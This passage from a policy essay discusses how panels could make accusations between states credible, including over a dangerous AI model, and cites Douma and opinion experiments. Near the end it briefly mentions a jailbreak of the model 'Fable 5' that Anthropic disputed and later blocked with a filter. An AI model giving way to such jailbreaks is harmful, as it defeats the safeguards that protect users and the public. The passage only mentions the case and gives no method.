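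The number of conditions in the table that a finding met does not predict who believed it. The OPCW met more of them over Douma than the US government did over Fable 5, and Russia still rejected its finding. The cryptography announcement, which accused nobody, met very few, yet the companies and the NSA acted on it at once. The conditions are better understood as reasons a finding deserves to be believed, and whether people believe it also depends on what they would lose by accepting it.

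A panel could also satisfy all six without serving their purpose, for example by appointing a timid challenger or writing a gist that left out the central allegation. To guard against this, it could publish how many documents the challenger asked for, how many the accuser refused to provide, and which parts of the finding changed as a result. The document counts would not reveal a pathogen or an informant.

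Meeting every condition takes time, and a dangerous model may be on sale in the meantime. A gist of the evidence and a quick reading by someone the accuser did not choose would be reasonable grounds for a temporary restriction. Sanctions that last for years should wait until the remaining conditions are met. The fifth condition needs an exception for working instructions, but the custodian could still release the experts' votes, their reasoning and the tests that cleared the model.

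### Rival governments and undecided ones

A government that strongly wants to reject a finding can usually find a way. It can call the evidence forged if State A shows it, or say that none exists if State A doesn't. In an experiment by Morse and Pratt that Chaudoin and Lim describe, replies from an accused country generally made people in the United States and a sample of 300 influential people worldwide less willing to punish it. Rebuttals from an international organisation reduced the effect of some of those replies.

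Rivals may find it easier to agree on procedures than on findings. Levite and colleagues' joint American and Chinese volume on cyber accusations includes a chapter on the legal problems with "ill-substantiated" ones. A government that complains of poorly supported accusations can hardly object in principle to receiving a gist of the evidence or to having its own expert in the closed room. It may still reject the finding, but it would have to explain what was wrong with a process it had helped to design.

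Undecided states are a more realistic audience. Chaudoin and Lim chose their four countries because none had joined the sanctions on Russia and their publics might lean either way. These countries' cooperation matters because goods or AI services that State A blocks could reach customers through them. Among people who trusted the ICC and doubted Russia's guilt, the ICC's accusation raised support for military aid to Ukraine by 0.22 points on a five-point scale. Support for sanctions rose by 0.14 points, which could have been due to chance. These are small changes in public opinion, and a government would also weigh its trade with the accused.

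State A would therefore do better to take its evidence to a panel before making a public accusation. If it announced the breach first, people who distrusted it might dismiss the panel's later finding as a favour to State A. State A should also let the panel reject the accusation, since a panel that has sometimes rejected its own members' accusations is more believable when it upholds one.

The finding can do some good even if State B does not accept it. State B could call the panel biased and quietly tell the laboratory to strengthen its safeguards, much as Anthropic disputed the danger of the Fable 5 jailbreak and then trained a filter to block it. Other governments could check for themselves whether the model had begun to refuse.
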